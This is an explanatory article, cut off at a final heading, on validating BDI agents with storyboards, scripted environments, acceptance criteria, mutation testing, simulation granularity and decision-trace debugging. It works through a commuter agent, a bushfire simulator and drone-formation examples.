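# Testing BDI agents with storyboards and scripted scenarios: what hand-built validation can and cannot show

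## What is a BDI agent, and what does it mean to test one with a storyboard?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs about its surroundings, receives goals and other events, and handles each one by choosing a plan that its designers wrote in advance. Engineers have built BDI agents to watch for faults on the space shuttle, to coordinate drones and to simulate how residents react to an approaching bushfire. The agent's choice of plan depends on its current beliefs, so the same program can behave differently from one run to the next. Designers therefore check an agent by running it. They often write a short story of events, play it to the agent in a simulated world, and compare each of the agent's decisions with the one they intended. The story and the intended decisions together make up a storyboard.

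The BDI model began in philosophy, with a theory of practical reasoning that Michael Bratman published in 1987. In his theory, a person who intends something, rather than just desiring it, is committed to it over time and makes further plans around it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave beliefs, goals and intentions a formal logic. During the 1980s, Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others at the research institute SRI International built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Its best-known application monitored the space shuttle's jet thrusters, using plans written by shuttle mission controllers. In 1996 Rao reduced PRS and its relatives to a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L), and most current work descends from it. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) cites recent surveys that put AgentSpeak(L) among the most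 widely adopted BDI designs. Programmers today write such agents in Jason, a Java-based interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, in the JaCaMo platform that builds on Jason, or in newer frameworks such as JaKtA. JaKtA is Kotlin-based and had a new release in May 2026 (University of Bologna, *jakta-bdi/jakta*, 2026).

### Beliefs, events, plans and intentions

In a running BDI agent, each psychological term names a piece of data. A belief is an entry in a store, such as "it is raining". Beliefs come from sensors, other agents' messages or the agent's own plans, and they can be incomplete or wrong (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*). A desire is a state of affairs the agent would bring about if it could, and a goal is a desire it has chosen to actively pursue.

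Goals need no separate mechanism because the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) treats a new goal as an event. When an agent acquires the goal of going home, the interpreter records a "new goal" event and looks for a plan that handles it. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, therefore list beliefs, events and plans, but not goals, as the key concepts of an implemented agent. Changes in belief are also events, so a cleaning robot can have a plan that starts when the belief "battery low" appears, without an explicit goal.

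A plan has three parts:

- an event pattern, which specifies the events the plan can handle;
- a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs that must come out true before the agent may use the plan;
- a body, which is a sequence of steps, each either an action or a sub-goal that needs a plan of its own.

*Generating Plans* is one of several papers that set this out in AgentSpeak notation. In the general form that *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives, a plan for cycling home would look roughly like this:

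```
+!go_home : not raining & have(bicycle) <- cycle_home.
```

The event (a new goal to go home) comes before the colon, the context condition between the colon and the arrow, and the action after the arrow. An agent's plan library is the set of plans its designers have written for it. In most BDI systems, a running agent only chooses plans from this library and never composes new ones.

Once the agent starts executing a plan, that plan is part of an intention. Because a step can be a sub-goal with its own plan, an intention usually holds more than one plan. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, define an intention as a stack, with the plan for the current sub-goal on top and the plan containing that sub-goal waiting underneath until the upper one finishes. An agent can also have several intentions and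 alternate between them.

### The execution cycle

Winikoff and Cranefield describe a cycle that, with variations, underlies many BDI platforms.

1. An event occurs. It can come from outside, or one of the agent's own plans can post it.
2. The interpreter collects the *relevant* plans, meaning those whose event pattern matches the event.
3. It evaluates the context condition of each relevant plan against the current beliefs. The plans that pass are *applicable*. If there are none, the event fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
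4. It selects one applicable plan.
5. It executes the body in order. A sub-goal posts a new event, and the cycle runs again for that event before the body continues. The plan succeeds if every step succeeds.
6. If a step fails, the interpreter abandons the rest of the body and failure handling begins.

Several of these steps leave room for choice. In step 3, a context condition can contain variables, so one written plan may yield several candidates. For example, a plan to "take a bus on line L", with the condition that line L stops nearby, yields one candidate for each line that does. In step 4, the selection rule varies between platforms, and in Bordini and colleagues' model the programmer can supply it.

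BDI platforms differ most in how they handle a failed plan. On many platforms, the interpreter picks another applicable plan, and the event fails only when no untried plan remains. Some platforms draw the alternatives from the original set of applicable plans, while others recheck the context conditions because the world may have changed while the first plan was running. Jason instead posts a failure event, for which the programmer can write a plan, and the language 2APL lets the programmer write rules that rewrite a failed plan into a different one. The rest of this discussion assumes the version in Winikoff and Cranefield's pseudocode, which rechecks the context conditions and excludes plans it has already tried.

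Baiardi and colleagues divide each pass through an AgentSpeak interpreter's cycle into sensing, deliberating and acting, and the agent executes one action per pass. A four-step plan therefore takes several passes, and new events can arrive between steps.

### An agent that has to get home

Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate the cycle with a small agent that has one goal, to go home, and three plans for achieving it.

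| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A (train) | A train is imminent | Walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch the train; walk home |
| B (bicycle) | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C (bus) | Always true | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

In an ordinary run, the goal arrives while the agent believes that a train is imminent. All three plans are relevant because they handle the same event. If it is also raining, only Plans A and C are applicable. The interpreter selects Plan A, and the agent walks to the station, finds the train on time, catches it and walks home. Every step has succeeded, so the plan succeeds, which means the goal succeeds too.

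The context conditions did not rule out the bus. The agent took the train because of the selection rule, and Winikoff and Cranefield deliberately assume no particular rule. Anyone who writes "the agent takes the train" as the expected decision is therefore testing the selection rule as well as the context conditions.

If the train is late, the agent again starts Plan A and walks to the station, but the second step, checking that the train is on time, fails. The interpreter drops the remaining two steps, marks Plan A as tried, and checks the conditions again. Rain still rules out the bicycle, which leaves Plan C. The agent walks to the bus stop and takes the bus home, so the goal succeeds even though Plan A failed.

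However, the failed plan has left the agent at the station instead of where it began. This matters if the rain has stopped by then. Plan B requires that the agent "has" a bicycle. If the designers meant only that it owns one, the plan will count as applicable even though the bicycle is still locked up outside the office. A storyboard that delays the train and then stops the rain would expose this problem, but one that begins with a dry afternoon and no train would not.

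The two ways of finding alternatives can lead to different results, as a bus strike shows. Suppose it is raining, no train is imminent, and the agent sets off for the bus (Plan C), its only applicable plan. The strike makes Plan C fail. If the rain has since stopped, an interpreter that rechecks the conditions will find Plan B, and the agent can cycle home. With the same plans, beliefs and events, an interpreter that kept the original set has no plans left, so the goal fails.

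### Successful runs and correct runs

The execution cycle classifies every run as successful or failed, but Winikoff and Cranefield warn against confusing success with correctness. A run counts as successful if the agent's plan completed, even if the agent did not behave as its specification requires and the run was therefore incorrect. The interpreter has no access to the specification, so its classification should not be used as the test result.

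Their examples come from traffic control. In the first, an agent might turn every signal at an intersection green and achieve its goal that way. The run is successful because each action worked, but the behaviour is plainly wrong. In the second, an agent has to route cars from one point to another, but an accident has blocked a key bridge between them, so the rational thing for the agent to do is fail. A tester who looked only at success would pass the first agent and report a fault in the second.

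The go-home agent can also go wrong unnoticed. If the late train arrives one minute after the agent has left for the bus, the interpreter will not return to Plan A, because it has already tried that plan for this goal. The agent gets home by bus, so the run is successful, but whether it is correct depends on what the designers wanted, which the three plans don't specify. Conversely, if there is a bus strike, steady rain and no train, the agent runs out of plans and fails to get home, which is the right result for the plans it has. The designers may well add a fourth plan for walking the whole way, but the agent made no mistake in choosing among the first three.

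### What a storyboard test consists of

The interpreter cannot judge whether the agent's decisions are correct, so a person has to specify the correct ones. In a storyboard test, they are written into the **storyboard**, a hand-written sequence of events with the decision the agent should make at each step. For the delayed train, the storyboard might begin with rain and an imminent train, where the agent should choose Plan A. The punctuality check would then fail, and the agent should switch to Plan C.

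The agent runs in a **scripted environment**, a simulated world that feeds it the storyboard's events and responds to its actions as written. For the go-home agent, the environment supplies the beliefs about rain and trains and makes the check at the station fail. It should do so identically every time. According to Baiardi and colleagues, this requires the clock, random numbers, perceptions, actions and messages between agents to go through the simulator. If an agent reads the computer's real clock or draws its own random numbers, a fault that appeared in one run may not recur in the next.

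Scripted environments are also used for agents other than BDI agents. *Quality Engineering in the Development of an Intelligent Agent* describes one for an agent that operates a remotely piloted aircraft with two human teammates, who communicate by text chat. A scripting language drives 40-minute missions with simulated teammates and environmental events. The developers reused chat messages from an earlier study for some of the material.

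While the test runs, the agent writes a **decision trace**, a time-ordered record of what it perceived, believed, considered and chose. The final outcome alone would often be too little evidence, since the go-home agent ends up at home whether it takes the train, bicycle or bus. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) used traces that also listed the plans that were not applicable at each choice.

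The **oracle** is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour counts as correct. It can be a formula. Baiardi and colleagues simulated sixteen drones that had to keep a circle around a moving leader, and their oracle computed where each drone should be and measured how far off it was. Their results also show that a test's outcome can depend on how faithfully the simulator models time. When the simulator advanced all the agents in lockstep, once per simulated second, the drones held the formation. When it allowed delays between the phases of each agent's cycle, as there would be on separate drones, the same program, judged by the same oracle, lost the formation at one cycle per second and coped only at two.

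A storyboard has a simpler oracle, the list of expected decisions, but its author still has to decide whether to judge the agent's choice or the result. Suppose a faulty timetable feed makes the agent believe in a train that does not exist. Plan A is then the right choice given the agent's beliefs, even though the walk will be wasted. The agent will pass if the author wrote "chooses Plan A", but it may fail because of the feed's error if the author wrote "is home within the hour".

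"Hand-built" means that people choose both the situations and the expected answers, but some tests hand-build only one of these. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a bushfire evacuation simulator in which BDI agents represent the residents. The simulation generated the situations, while the expectations came from discussions with domain experts and programmers. One expectation was that full-time residents with dependents should, as part of their first response to the fire, eventually go to where those dependents are. The team wrote each expectation as an acceptance criterion, a checkable statement of the form "given a condition, when a trigger occurs, then a result follows".

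The experts wrote some of these stories, but they typically had a high-level, incomplete picture of how the residents should behave and had not always thought through what their requirements implied. The developers added other stories because they knew how the modelled behaviours played out in particular situations.

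## How is a storyboard turned into a test that can be run?

In the delayed-train story, it is raining, the agent walks to the station, the train is late, and the agent takes the bus instead. To run this as a test, someone has to decide what the agent perceives and when, which of its actions succeed, how long they take, and which decisions count as correct. Researchers have developed two main formats for writing this down. Designers either list the sequences of inputs and outputs they would accept or write short conditional statements about the agent's behaviour.

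### Scenarios in the Prometheus method

Prometheus is a method for designing agent systems, from the initial specification to each agent's plans. Its users write scenarios early in the design. A scenario begins with a trigger, such as a percept (information that reaches the agent from its environment), followed by a sequence of steps. A step can be a percept, an action, a goal or another scenario. Designers originally described departures from the main sequence in free text, which a program could not compare with a run.

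*Scenarios for System Requirements Traceability and Testing* (Thangarajah, Jayatilleke and Padgham, 2011) added the structure needed for that comparison. Designers list all the valid sequences of percepts and actions for each scenario and each of its variations. In one example, an online bookshop receives an order for a book that is out of stock. The system should notify the customer and order more copies, and either action can come first, so the variation needs two sequences. Such lists can grow quickly, since five independent actions could occur in 120 different sequences.

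Each scenario also has a test descriptor, which lists the relevant variables, their permitted values and any set-up procedures. In the bookshop, one variable is the number of copies in stock, which can be any whole number from zero upwards. Testers can group the numbers that should produce the same behaviour, with one group for enough copies and another for too few, and try examples from each. For the go-home agent, the variables would include the rain, the bicycle and the minutes until the next train.

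Links between the scenario and the rest of the design help keep the two consistent. If a designer deletes an action that a scenario still uses, the Prometheus software offers to delete the scenario's step too. The software also creates empty plans from the goals. If there were three ways to achieve the goal of going home, it would create a plan for each, and the designer would write the context conditions that determine which plan applies.

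Thangarajah and colleagues propose running a scenario by connecting the BDI agents to a simulator, where each agent has a counterpart that delivers its percepts and carries out its actions. Two extra agents manage the test. One, in the simulator, sends out the starting values. The other, among the BDI agents, passes these values on and reports when everything is ready. Each agent under test needs an additional plan to accept the values, so the tested program differs slightly from the one that will be deployed. After this setup, the simulator delivers the trigger, and the test software records every percept and action until a preset time limit.

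If the recorded sequence is on the list, the test passes. If it is not, the agent may have a fault, or the designers may have overlooked a valid sequence, and someone has to study the run to find out which. Listed sequences that never occur are also worth investigating, because there may be too few test cases, the program may be unable to produce a sequence that it should, or the designers may have listed an impossible one.

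The method tests one scenario at a time, although an agent in use may be handling several at once. Its designers left evaluation on real applications to future work. The lists contain no beliefs or plans, so an agent that walked from the station to the bus stop for the wrong reason would pass.

### Given, when and then

The acceptance criteria in the bushfire study come from agile software development, in which teams work in short cycles and revise the requirements as they go. Agile teams often begin with a user story, which describes what a user wants in the form "As a (role), I want to (do something), so that (reason)". A system story describes what the program must do to meet that need. Each story has acceptance criteria, which list the preconditions, the trigger and the expected results on separate *Given*, *When* and *Then* lines.

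Rodriguez and colleagues adapted this format to BDI agents in 2022. In their version, a Given line can specify the agent's type, such as "full-time resident", or one of its beliefs. The When line can be a percept or a belief. Each Then line is a belief the agent should hold. The notation also treats the agent's current goal and plan as beliefs, so a criterion can require the agent to have chosen a particular plan, which a Prometheus sequence cannot do.

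Every Then line also contains one of four words: "immediately", "eventually", "always" or "never". Rodriguez and colleagues give these their usual meanings, but testers still have to settle some details. "Immediately" could refer to the same simulation step or the next one. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that waited at the station for two hours before trying the bus would meet the criterion. The result can also depend on when the run stops. In the bushfire evaluation, a few apparent failures occurred only because the simulation ended too soon.

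A Then line can contain only one of these words and one condition, so an author can't directly write "reaches the bus stop within ten minutes of the delay". The author could have the agent keep a belief about how long it has been waiting and require that this "never" exceeds ten minutes, but that would mean changing the agent to test it.

To check the criteria, the 2022 software reconstructs each agent's beliefs at every time step from a log, then turns each criterion into a database query. It reports a strong failure if the trigger occurred, the preconditions held and the expected result did not follow. It reports a weak failure if the trigger never occurred, or if the preconditions were false whenever it did. A weak failure may mean that the agent has a fault, that the criterion is wrong, or that the run did not test the criterion. For example, a storyboard in which every train is on time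 cannot confirm that the agent handles delays correctly.

A Prometheus sequence describes a whole run from trigger to end, while an acceptance criterion describes one relationship that testers can check in any run where its trigger occurs. One criterion can therefore serve many storyboards.

### From sentences to code

The 2022 software needs the log of a complete, working system. *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) describes a framework that can also test parts of an agent while programmers are still building it. The framework follows behaviour-driven development, in which the team writes the acceptance criteria and the tests before the code. The paper's running example, written in the agent language SARL, is a drone that searches for disaster victims.

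The framework divides system stories into four types. A goal story specifies when the agent can adopt a goal, when the goal has succeeded or failed, and which plans apply to it. A plan story describes the observable behaviour of one plan. A belief inference story specifies how the agent should derive one belief from another, for example that a battery charge of 24% counts as "low". A perception story describes how the agent should respond to a percept.

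The tests run mostly on standard tools for the Java programming language. One of them, Cucumber, reads each line of a criterion and looks for a method (a small piece of code) whose label matches it. Methods for Given lines set up the agent's beliefs, those for When lines supply the trigger, and those for Then lines check the result. In one criterion, a drone receives a new area to explore and should start looking for victims there. The When method delivers the assignment to a special test agent. The Then method uses Mockito, a tool for replacing parts of a program with stand-ins, to check that the agent has posted the goal of detecting victims. When the researchers disabled the line of code that posts this goal, the test report highlighted the corresponding line of the criterion.

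Programmers still have to write these methods by hand, and they can change the meaning of a criterion in the process. This happens in a small way in the published drone example, where the written criterion is that the goal of exploring an area succeeds if the agent believes it has explored *more than* 95% of it. The Given method sets the explored share to *exactly* 95%, and the agent's code treats 95% as enough, so the test passes, although an agent that followed the written criterion would fail it.

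The framework also uses mutation testing to check the tests themselves. The tool PITest makes small changes to the agent's code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered version, or "mutant". If the tests still pass, they have missed the change. The drone tests detected 92% of the mutants. In one mutant they missed, the 95% condition was replaced with "true", so the drone would treat any area as fully explored whenever it checked. The tests missed it because the criteria specified only when the goal should succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues added a criterion for areas below 95%, and the tests then detected the mutant.

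Storyboards can also easily omit what the agent should not do, because a story naturally describes what it should do. A criterion that the go-home agent goes to the station when a train is imminent needs a matching criterion that it stays away when there is no train. Mutation testing can reveal such gaps, but PITest changes the Java code that SARL generates. It therefore cannot make some changes that would be simple in SARL itself, such as altering the order in which the agent considers its plans. Changing that order could send the go-home agent to the bus stop when the designers wanted it to take the train.

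### The delayed train in full

Before writing the delayed-train storyboard, the designers need to decide how the agent selects a plan. This example assumes that the agent takes the first applicable plan in the order train (Plan A), bicycle (Plan B), bus (Plan C).

| Simulated time | What the environment delivers | Expected decision | Scripted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Percepts: it is raining; the next train is at 17:12; a bicycle is available | None, since the agent has no goal yet | None |
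| 17:01 | New goal: go home | Choose Plan A and walk to the station | Succeeds at 17:09 |
| 17:09 | Percept: at the station | Check that the train is on time | Fails at 17:10 |
| 17:10 | Percept: the train is delayed (it is still raining) | Drop Plan A, choose Plan C and walk to the bus stop | Succeeds at 17:15 |
| 17:15 | Percept: at the bus stop | Check that buses are running | Succeeds at 17:16 |
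| 17:16 | Nothing new | Catch the bus | Succeeds at 17:35 |
| 17:35 | Percept: at the stop near home | Walk home | Succeeds at 17:40 |
| 17:40 | Percept: at home | None, since the goal has succeeded | None |

Two acceptance criteria, in the 2022 notation, cover the agent's main decisions:

```
Scenario: The agent sets out for an imminent train
  Given agent is type Commuter
  Given it believes raining is true
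  Given it believes train_imminent is true
  When it believes current_goal is GoHome
  Then immediately it believes current_plan is PlanA

Scenario: The agent takes the bus if the train is delayed
  Given agent is type Commuter
  Given it believes raining is true
  Given it believes current_goal is GoHome
  When it sees train_delayed
  Then eventually it believes current_plan is PlanC
  Then never it believes current_plan is PlanB
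  Then eventually it believes location is home
```

The "never" line can catch a mistake in Plan B's context condition, which should rule out the bicycle when it rains. If a programmer left the rain out of that condition, the agent would try to cycle before turning to the bus. If cycling failed, it would still choose Plan C and get home "eventually", so the other two Then lines would pass.

The final line checks only whether the agent *believes* it is at home. If a faulty location percept arrived while the agent was still on the bus, the criterion would be met. To check where the agent really is, a tester has to compare this belief with the environment's record.

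The table also has no entry for actions its author did not expect. For example, if the tester lets the rain stop at 17:10, the agent will try to ride the bicycle it left at the office, and the environment has to return some result. If the environment reports success for every action without a scripted result, the agent will get home even though the bicycle is still at the office, and a test that checks only the outcome will pass. It is safer to stop the run by default and report the unexpected action.

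### What the scripted environment has to supply

Engineers who test automated cars also use storyboards. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, maintains a file format called OpenSCENARIO for describing traffic in driving simulations. According to ASAM's *Storyboard and entities*, a storyboard in this format sets the starting positions and speeds and can contain one or more stories. Each story consists of acts, which determine when things happen. The acts contain groups of manoeuvres, which determine who does what. An event within a manoeuvre takes place when its condition becomes true.

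Conditions of this kind would also be useful for the go-home agent. The table above delays the train at 17:10 because the agent is expected to reach the station at 17:09. If a later version walks more slowly, the news will arrive while the agent is still on the way, and the test will no longer exercise a failed check at the station. A script that delays the train "when the agent reaches the station" avoids this problem.

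However, an OpenSCENARIO storyboard has no oracle. ASAM's *Introduction* to version 1.4.0, released in May 2026, explicitly leaves test verdicts outside the standard, so testers have to add them by other means. For example, scenario_runner's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes how users of that program, which runs OpenSCENARIO files, can write pass/fail criteria as conditions for stopping the run.

A BDI agent's test environment has to supply percepts, action results, any other agents and a clock. Simplifying any of these can hide a fault.

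The test author has to decide how much of the agent's processing of percepts to include. The table supplies the time of the next train, and the agent has to work out that 17:12 is "imminent". Inserting the belief `train_imminent` directly would be easier, but the test would then skip the code that compares the timetable with the clock. Some beliefs come straight from a sensor and involve no reasoning. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues found that their tests did not cover the drone's battery reading, and recommend testing such readings in the sensor software instead.

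A tester can also leave a percept out, which Thangarajah and colleagues suggest as a way to find out whether a system copes when expected information never arrives. In the delayed-train story, the station check could return no answer. An agent with no time limit on that step would then wait indefinitely. The original script could not reveal this fault because its check always fails promptly.

A test author can either fix the results of actions in advance or simulate their effects. Fixed results are easy to write and repeat, and they let a tester force a rare failure at a chosen moment. But they can contradict the rest of the simulated world, as with the missing bicycle. In the bookshop simulation, a request for payment prompts the simulated customer to supply the payment details as a new percept. Simulating effects takes more work, and the simulation can have faults of its own. Some tests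 use Mockito only to check that the agent issued the right command, so they don't show whether the command would have worked.

Stand-ins for other agents tend to be too reliable. Suppose the go-home agent asks a timetable agent about delays. The simplest stand-in replies immediately, exactly once and in the right format, so an agent that cannot handle a late, missing or repeated reply can still pass every test with it. Baiardi and colleagues recommend sending messages through the simulated environment, where testers can delay them, lose them or limit how far they travel. Stand-ins can also generate the scenarios. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016), special BDI agents do this by sending beliefs to the agents that model a robot and its surroundings.

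The clock causes subtler problems, because the simulator controls both when events occur and when in its cycle the agent can notice them.

### Running the same agent in a simulator

Most simulators model agents more simply than BDI languages do, so developers have often had to rewrite a BDI agent for the simulator and maintain two versions. A test of one version may then miss a fault in the other. Some teams have instead added simulation features to a BDI platform, or connected a platform to a separate simulator and synchronised the two. Baiardi and colleagues combined JaKtA with Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator, so that the simulator runs the BDI interpreter directly.

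Alchemist is a discrete-event simulator. It does not advance the world in fixed steps, but jumps from one scheduled event to the next. To run a BDI agent this way, developers have to decide how much of the agent's cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting to put into a single simulated event. Nothing else can happen in the simulation until that event is over. The prototype offers three options:

| One simulated event contains | What the simulation cannot show |
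|---|---|
| A full cycle of every agent | Agents running at different speeds, or the world changing during a cycle |
| A full cycle of one agent | The world changing between an agent's sensing and its action |
| One phase of one agent's cycle (sensing, deliberating or acting) | The world changing during a phase |

An even finer option would give each belief update or new goal its own simulated event. Baiardi and colleagues did not implement it because an outside observer could not tell its behaviour from that of the phase-by-phase version. It would mainly be useful for testing the interpreter. The coarsest option resembles a simulation mode that Jason provides, in which every agent completes one cycle per step.

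These differences can matter even for a single agent. Suppose the go-home agent senses dry weather, chooses the bicycle and is about to leave when it starts to rain. If the whole cycle is one simulated event, the rain can begin only before the agent senses the weather or after it has set off, so no storyboard can include this case.

The study's test case was the drone formation described earlier. The leader's path had a radius of 5 metres, and the followers had to stay evenly spaced 2.5 metres from the leader. They could receive messages only within 5 metres and fly at no more than one metre per second. The researchers ran each configuration 100 times, for 1,500 simulated seconds, with different starting positions and event timings. They measured the error by summing the squares of the followers' distances from their ideal positions.

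When all the agents' cycles had the same frequency, the phase-by-phase version needed two cycles per second to hold the formation, while both coarser versions held it with one. When the timing of the cycles was made moderately irregular, the version that treated one agent's cycle as a single event also showed errors at one cycle per second, but both it and the phase-by-phase version worked reasonably well at two. With more irregularity, these two versions gave different results even at two cycles per second. A coarser simulation can therefore reveal some timing faults, but it tends to overestimate how well agents perform when they are only just fast enough for their task.

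Dividing the cycle into phases let Baiardi and colleagues simulate delays within a cycle, but they had to choose how long those delays would be, so the drones' loss of formation cannot be attributed to the division alone. They gave deliberation and action random delays that averaged one second each at one cycle per second, and half a second each at two. Doubling the frequency therefore also halved the delays, and their effects cannot be separated. The researchers had also deliberately written a simple program that relied on close synchronisation. The experiment shows that a coarse simulation can hide a serious fault, but not how often this happens with more carefully designed agents.

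The team also ran the same agent code outside the simulator, as an ordinary desktop program with a separate thread for each drone. The error did not settle towards zero, which Baiardi and colleagues take as support for the phase-by-phase version. They call this a real-world deployment, but it used no physical drones, and the program still simulated the drones' movements and messages. The agents ran as fast as the processor allowed, so this run could not confirm that two cycles per second would be enough.

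The agent code did not have to change, because it got everything it needed from the outside world through an interface that both the simulator and the desktop program could provide. The developers still had to write the simulated world separately and choose its delays. Using the same agent code removes the risk of testing an outdated copy, but a test can still pass because the simulated world is easier to handle than the real one.

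## What does a decision trace show that the outcome does not?

In the bushfire simulator, a resident who drives across town may be going to a dependent, going home first or leaving the area. These journeys can look the same on a map. The simulator's programmers and the domain experts tell them apart by reading each resident's decision trace in the simulator's log.

### What the bushfire log records

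Each line of the log has five fields, separated by vertical bars: the simulation step, the simulated time, the type of agent, the agent's number and a detail, which takes one of four forms. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example `42930|11:55:30|ResidentFullTime|8344|saw embers`. Lines logged before the simulation starts have the step number −1.

| First word | What the line records | Example |
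|---|---|---|
| saw | A percept | `saw embers` |
| believes | The new value of a belief | `believes anxietyFromSituation=0.3` |
| thinks | Whether a plan is applicable to a goal | `thinks GoalInitialResponse~>PlanDoNothing is applicable` |
| will | The plan the agent chose | `will GoalInitialResponse~>PlanResponseWhenDependentsNearby` |

The last two examples come from the same decision. The log lists four plans for the resident's first response to the fire. The plans for residents with distant dependents and for those with none were not applicable, but the plan for nearby dependents and the plan to do nothing both were. The resident went to its dependents, as a tester would hope, but the context conditions would also have let it stay where it was, and only the selection rule prevented that.

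A "believes" line records a single belief, so the testing software has to reconstruct everything the agent believed at a given moment. It picks out the lines with one agent's number and reads them in time order. Each "believes" line replaces the old value of that belief and leaves the others unchanged. The software also treats percepts, goals and chosen plans as changes of belief, and it stores the complete set of beliefs for every step.

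Storing complete states takes a lot of space. About 41,000 log lines from forty residents expanded into more than five million belief states. The method also relies on the program logging every change. If the program changes a belief without logging it, the rebuilt state will be wrong until the next logged change to that belief.

### The right bus for the wrong reason

Suppose the go-home agent is at the office on a day when the rain stopped at 16:40. No train is imminent, and a colleague has borrowed the agent's bicycle. The bus is therefore the right choice, and the storyboard's author writes "choose Plan C" as the expected decision. The agent again considers its plans in the order train, bicycle, bus. In the bushfire format, with one step per minute from 16:00, its trace might be:

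```
-1|16:00|Commuter|1|believes raining=true
-1|16:00|Commuter|1|believes have_bicycle=true
-1|16:00|Commuter|1|believes train_imminent=false
40|16:40|Commuter|1|saw rain_stopped
61|17:01|Commuter|1|believes current_goal=GoHome
61|17:01|Commuter|1|thinks GoHome~>PlanA is not applicable
61|17:01|Commuter|1|thinks GoHome~>PlanB is not applicable
61|17:01|Commuter|1|thinks GoHome~>PlanC is applicable
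61|17:01|Commuter|1|will GoHome~>PlanC
98|17:38|Commuter|1|believes location=home
```

The agent gets home, so a check on the outcome passes, as does a check on the chosen plan. But no "believes" line follows the percept at 16:40, so the rebuilt state at 17:01 still contains `raining=true`. The agent rejected the bicycle because of rain that had stopped twenty minutes earlier. A check that the agent believes it is dry immediately after seeing the rain stop would fail at step 40.

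On another dry day, with the bicycle parked outside the office, the agent would leave it there and wait for a bus. If the programmer corrects the belief about the rain, Plan B becomes applicable in the storyboard, because its ambiguous bicycle condition is true even of a bicycle the agent merely owns. The agent then tries to cycle home on the bicycle its colleague has taken. The false belief had hidden the fault in Plan B, so the storyboard starts to fail only after the belief is corrected.

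### Checking beliefs while the agent runs

Sudeikat, Braubach and colleagues (2006), in *On the Validation of Belief–Desire–Intention Agents*, draw on a general account of why faults stay hidden. A test can reveal a fault through a program's output only if the faulty code runs, it makes the program's data wrong, and the wrong data then affects the output. In the bus example, the data became wrong but the output stayed correct. Their remedy is to check the data directly with assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into a program and expects to be true whenever the program evaluates them.

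Sudeikat and colleagues added assertions to Jadex, a Java-based BDI platform. A programmer can attach an assertion to a belief, a goal or a plan, and the platform evaluates it whenever that element changes state. If the assertion is false, the programmer gets a warning that identifies the agent and the element. In their example, simulated robots mine ore on Mars. One robot keeps a list of ore locations, and an assertion checks that the list is never longer than the number of deposits in the simulated world.

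The programmer has to attach the assertion to the right element. For the go-home agent, the obvious assertion is that the belief about rain matches the simulated weather. If it were attached to Plan C, it would produce a warning at 17:01, when the agent chose the bus. If it were attached to the belief itself, which is the more obvious place, it might never run, because the fault is that this belief does not change when it should.

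Assertions also run inside the agent, so they can slow it down or, if badly written, alter its behaviour. Sudeikat and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on the mining robots but did not measure the slowdown or count the faults the assertions detected.

### Working backwards from a decision

The warning at 17:01 would come 21 minutes after the agent went wrong. An ordinary debugger helps only a little here, because it pauses a program at a point the programmer chooses and then runs it forwards. To find an earlier cause, the programmer has to restart the program and guess where to pause it.

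Omniscient debugging avoids this by recording the run so that the programmer can move through it in either direction. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker built such a debugger for the agent language GOAL in 2017. It records changes to the agent's beliefs and goals and can use them to rebuild the state at any point, which avoids much of the overhead of saving the full state at every step. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues later adapted the technique for Gwendolen, a language whose agents can alternate between several intentions. They numbered each intention so that a reader can follow it through a log that mixes several.

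Their log also records which context conditions were true, which plans were applicable and which plan the agent selected. These details make the log long. In one tutorial example, it takes half a dozen entries just to record a robot adopting the goal of holding a piece of rubble. A programmer can step back through such a log but still has to work out which of the earlier entries matter.

Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, automates part of that work. He defines an explanation of an action as an earlier point in the run where something else could have happened and would have prevented the action. For example, a different plan could have been applicable, or a step could have failed. Since there are usually many such points, his software reports the nearest ones, and the programmer can ask "why?" again about each part of the answer.

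For an action inside a plan, the answer combines four conditions:

```
why(action) = the goal that the plan serves was posted
          AND the plan's context condition was true
          AND every plan earlier in the order was inapplicable,
              or the agent had tried it and it had failed
          AND every earlier step in the plan succeeded
```

A programmer can also ask why the agent did *not* do something, or why it did or did not believe something. With the go-home agent, the answer to "Why did you not cycle home?" would be that Plan B's context condition was false. The answer to "Why did you believe that it was raining?" would be that this had been true since the start of the run. A programmer who knows that the rain stopped at 16:40 could then investigate why the agent's belief was not updated.

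The run in Winikoff's worked example also ends well. An agent has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. It picks up a blue block, walks to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too. The attempt fails because the agent can hold only one block. Failure handling then selects the delivery plan, and the agent completes the sequence correctly, so a test of the final result would pass.

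The programmer asks why the agent tried to pick up the second block. The answer includes the plan's context condition, which requires, among other things, that the agent is not holding *that* block. The programmer then asks why the agent believed this, and the software shows that it had been true from the start. The programmer realises that the condition should have required the agent not to be holding *any* block.

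The evidence that such questions save time comes from other kinds of programming. Winikoff cites studies by Ko and Myers, who developed the approach for Alice and Java. Alice programmers who could ask "why" questions found faults eight times faster. With Java, novices who had the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff expected similar benefits for agents but left a user study to future work. His prototype handled one agent with one intention at a time and did not cover plans that start when a belief changes. Koeman and colleagues' version handles several intentions but supports only "why" questions, not "why not" questions.

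### Comparing the agent's run with the tester's

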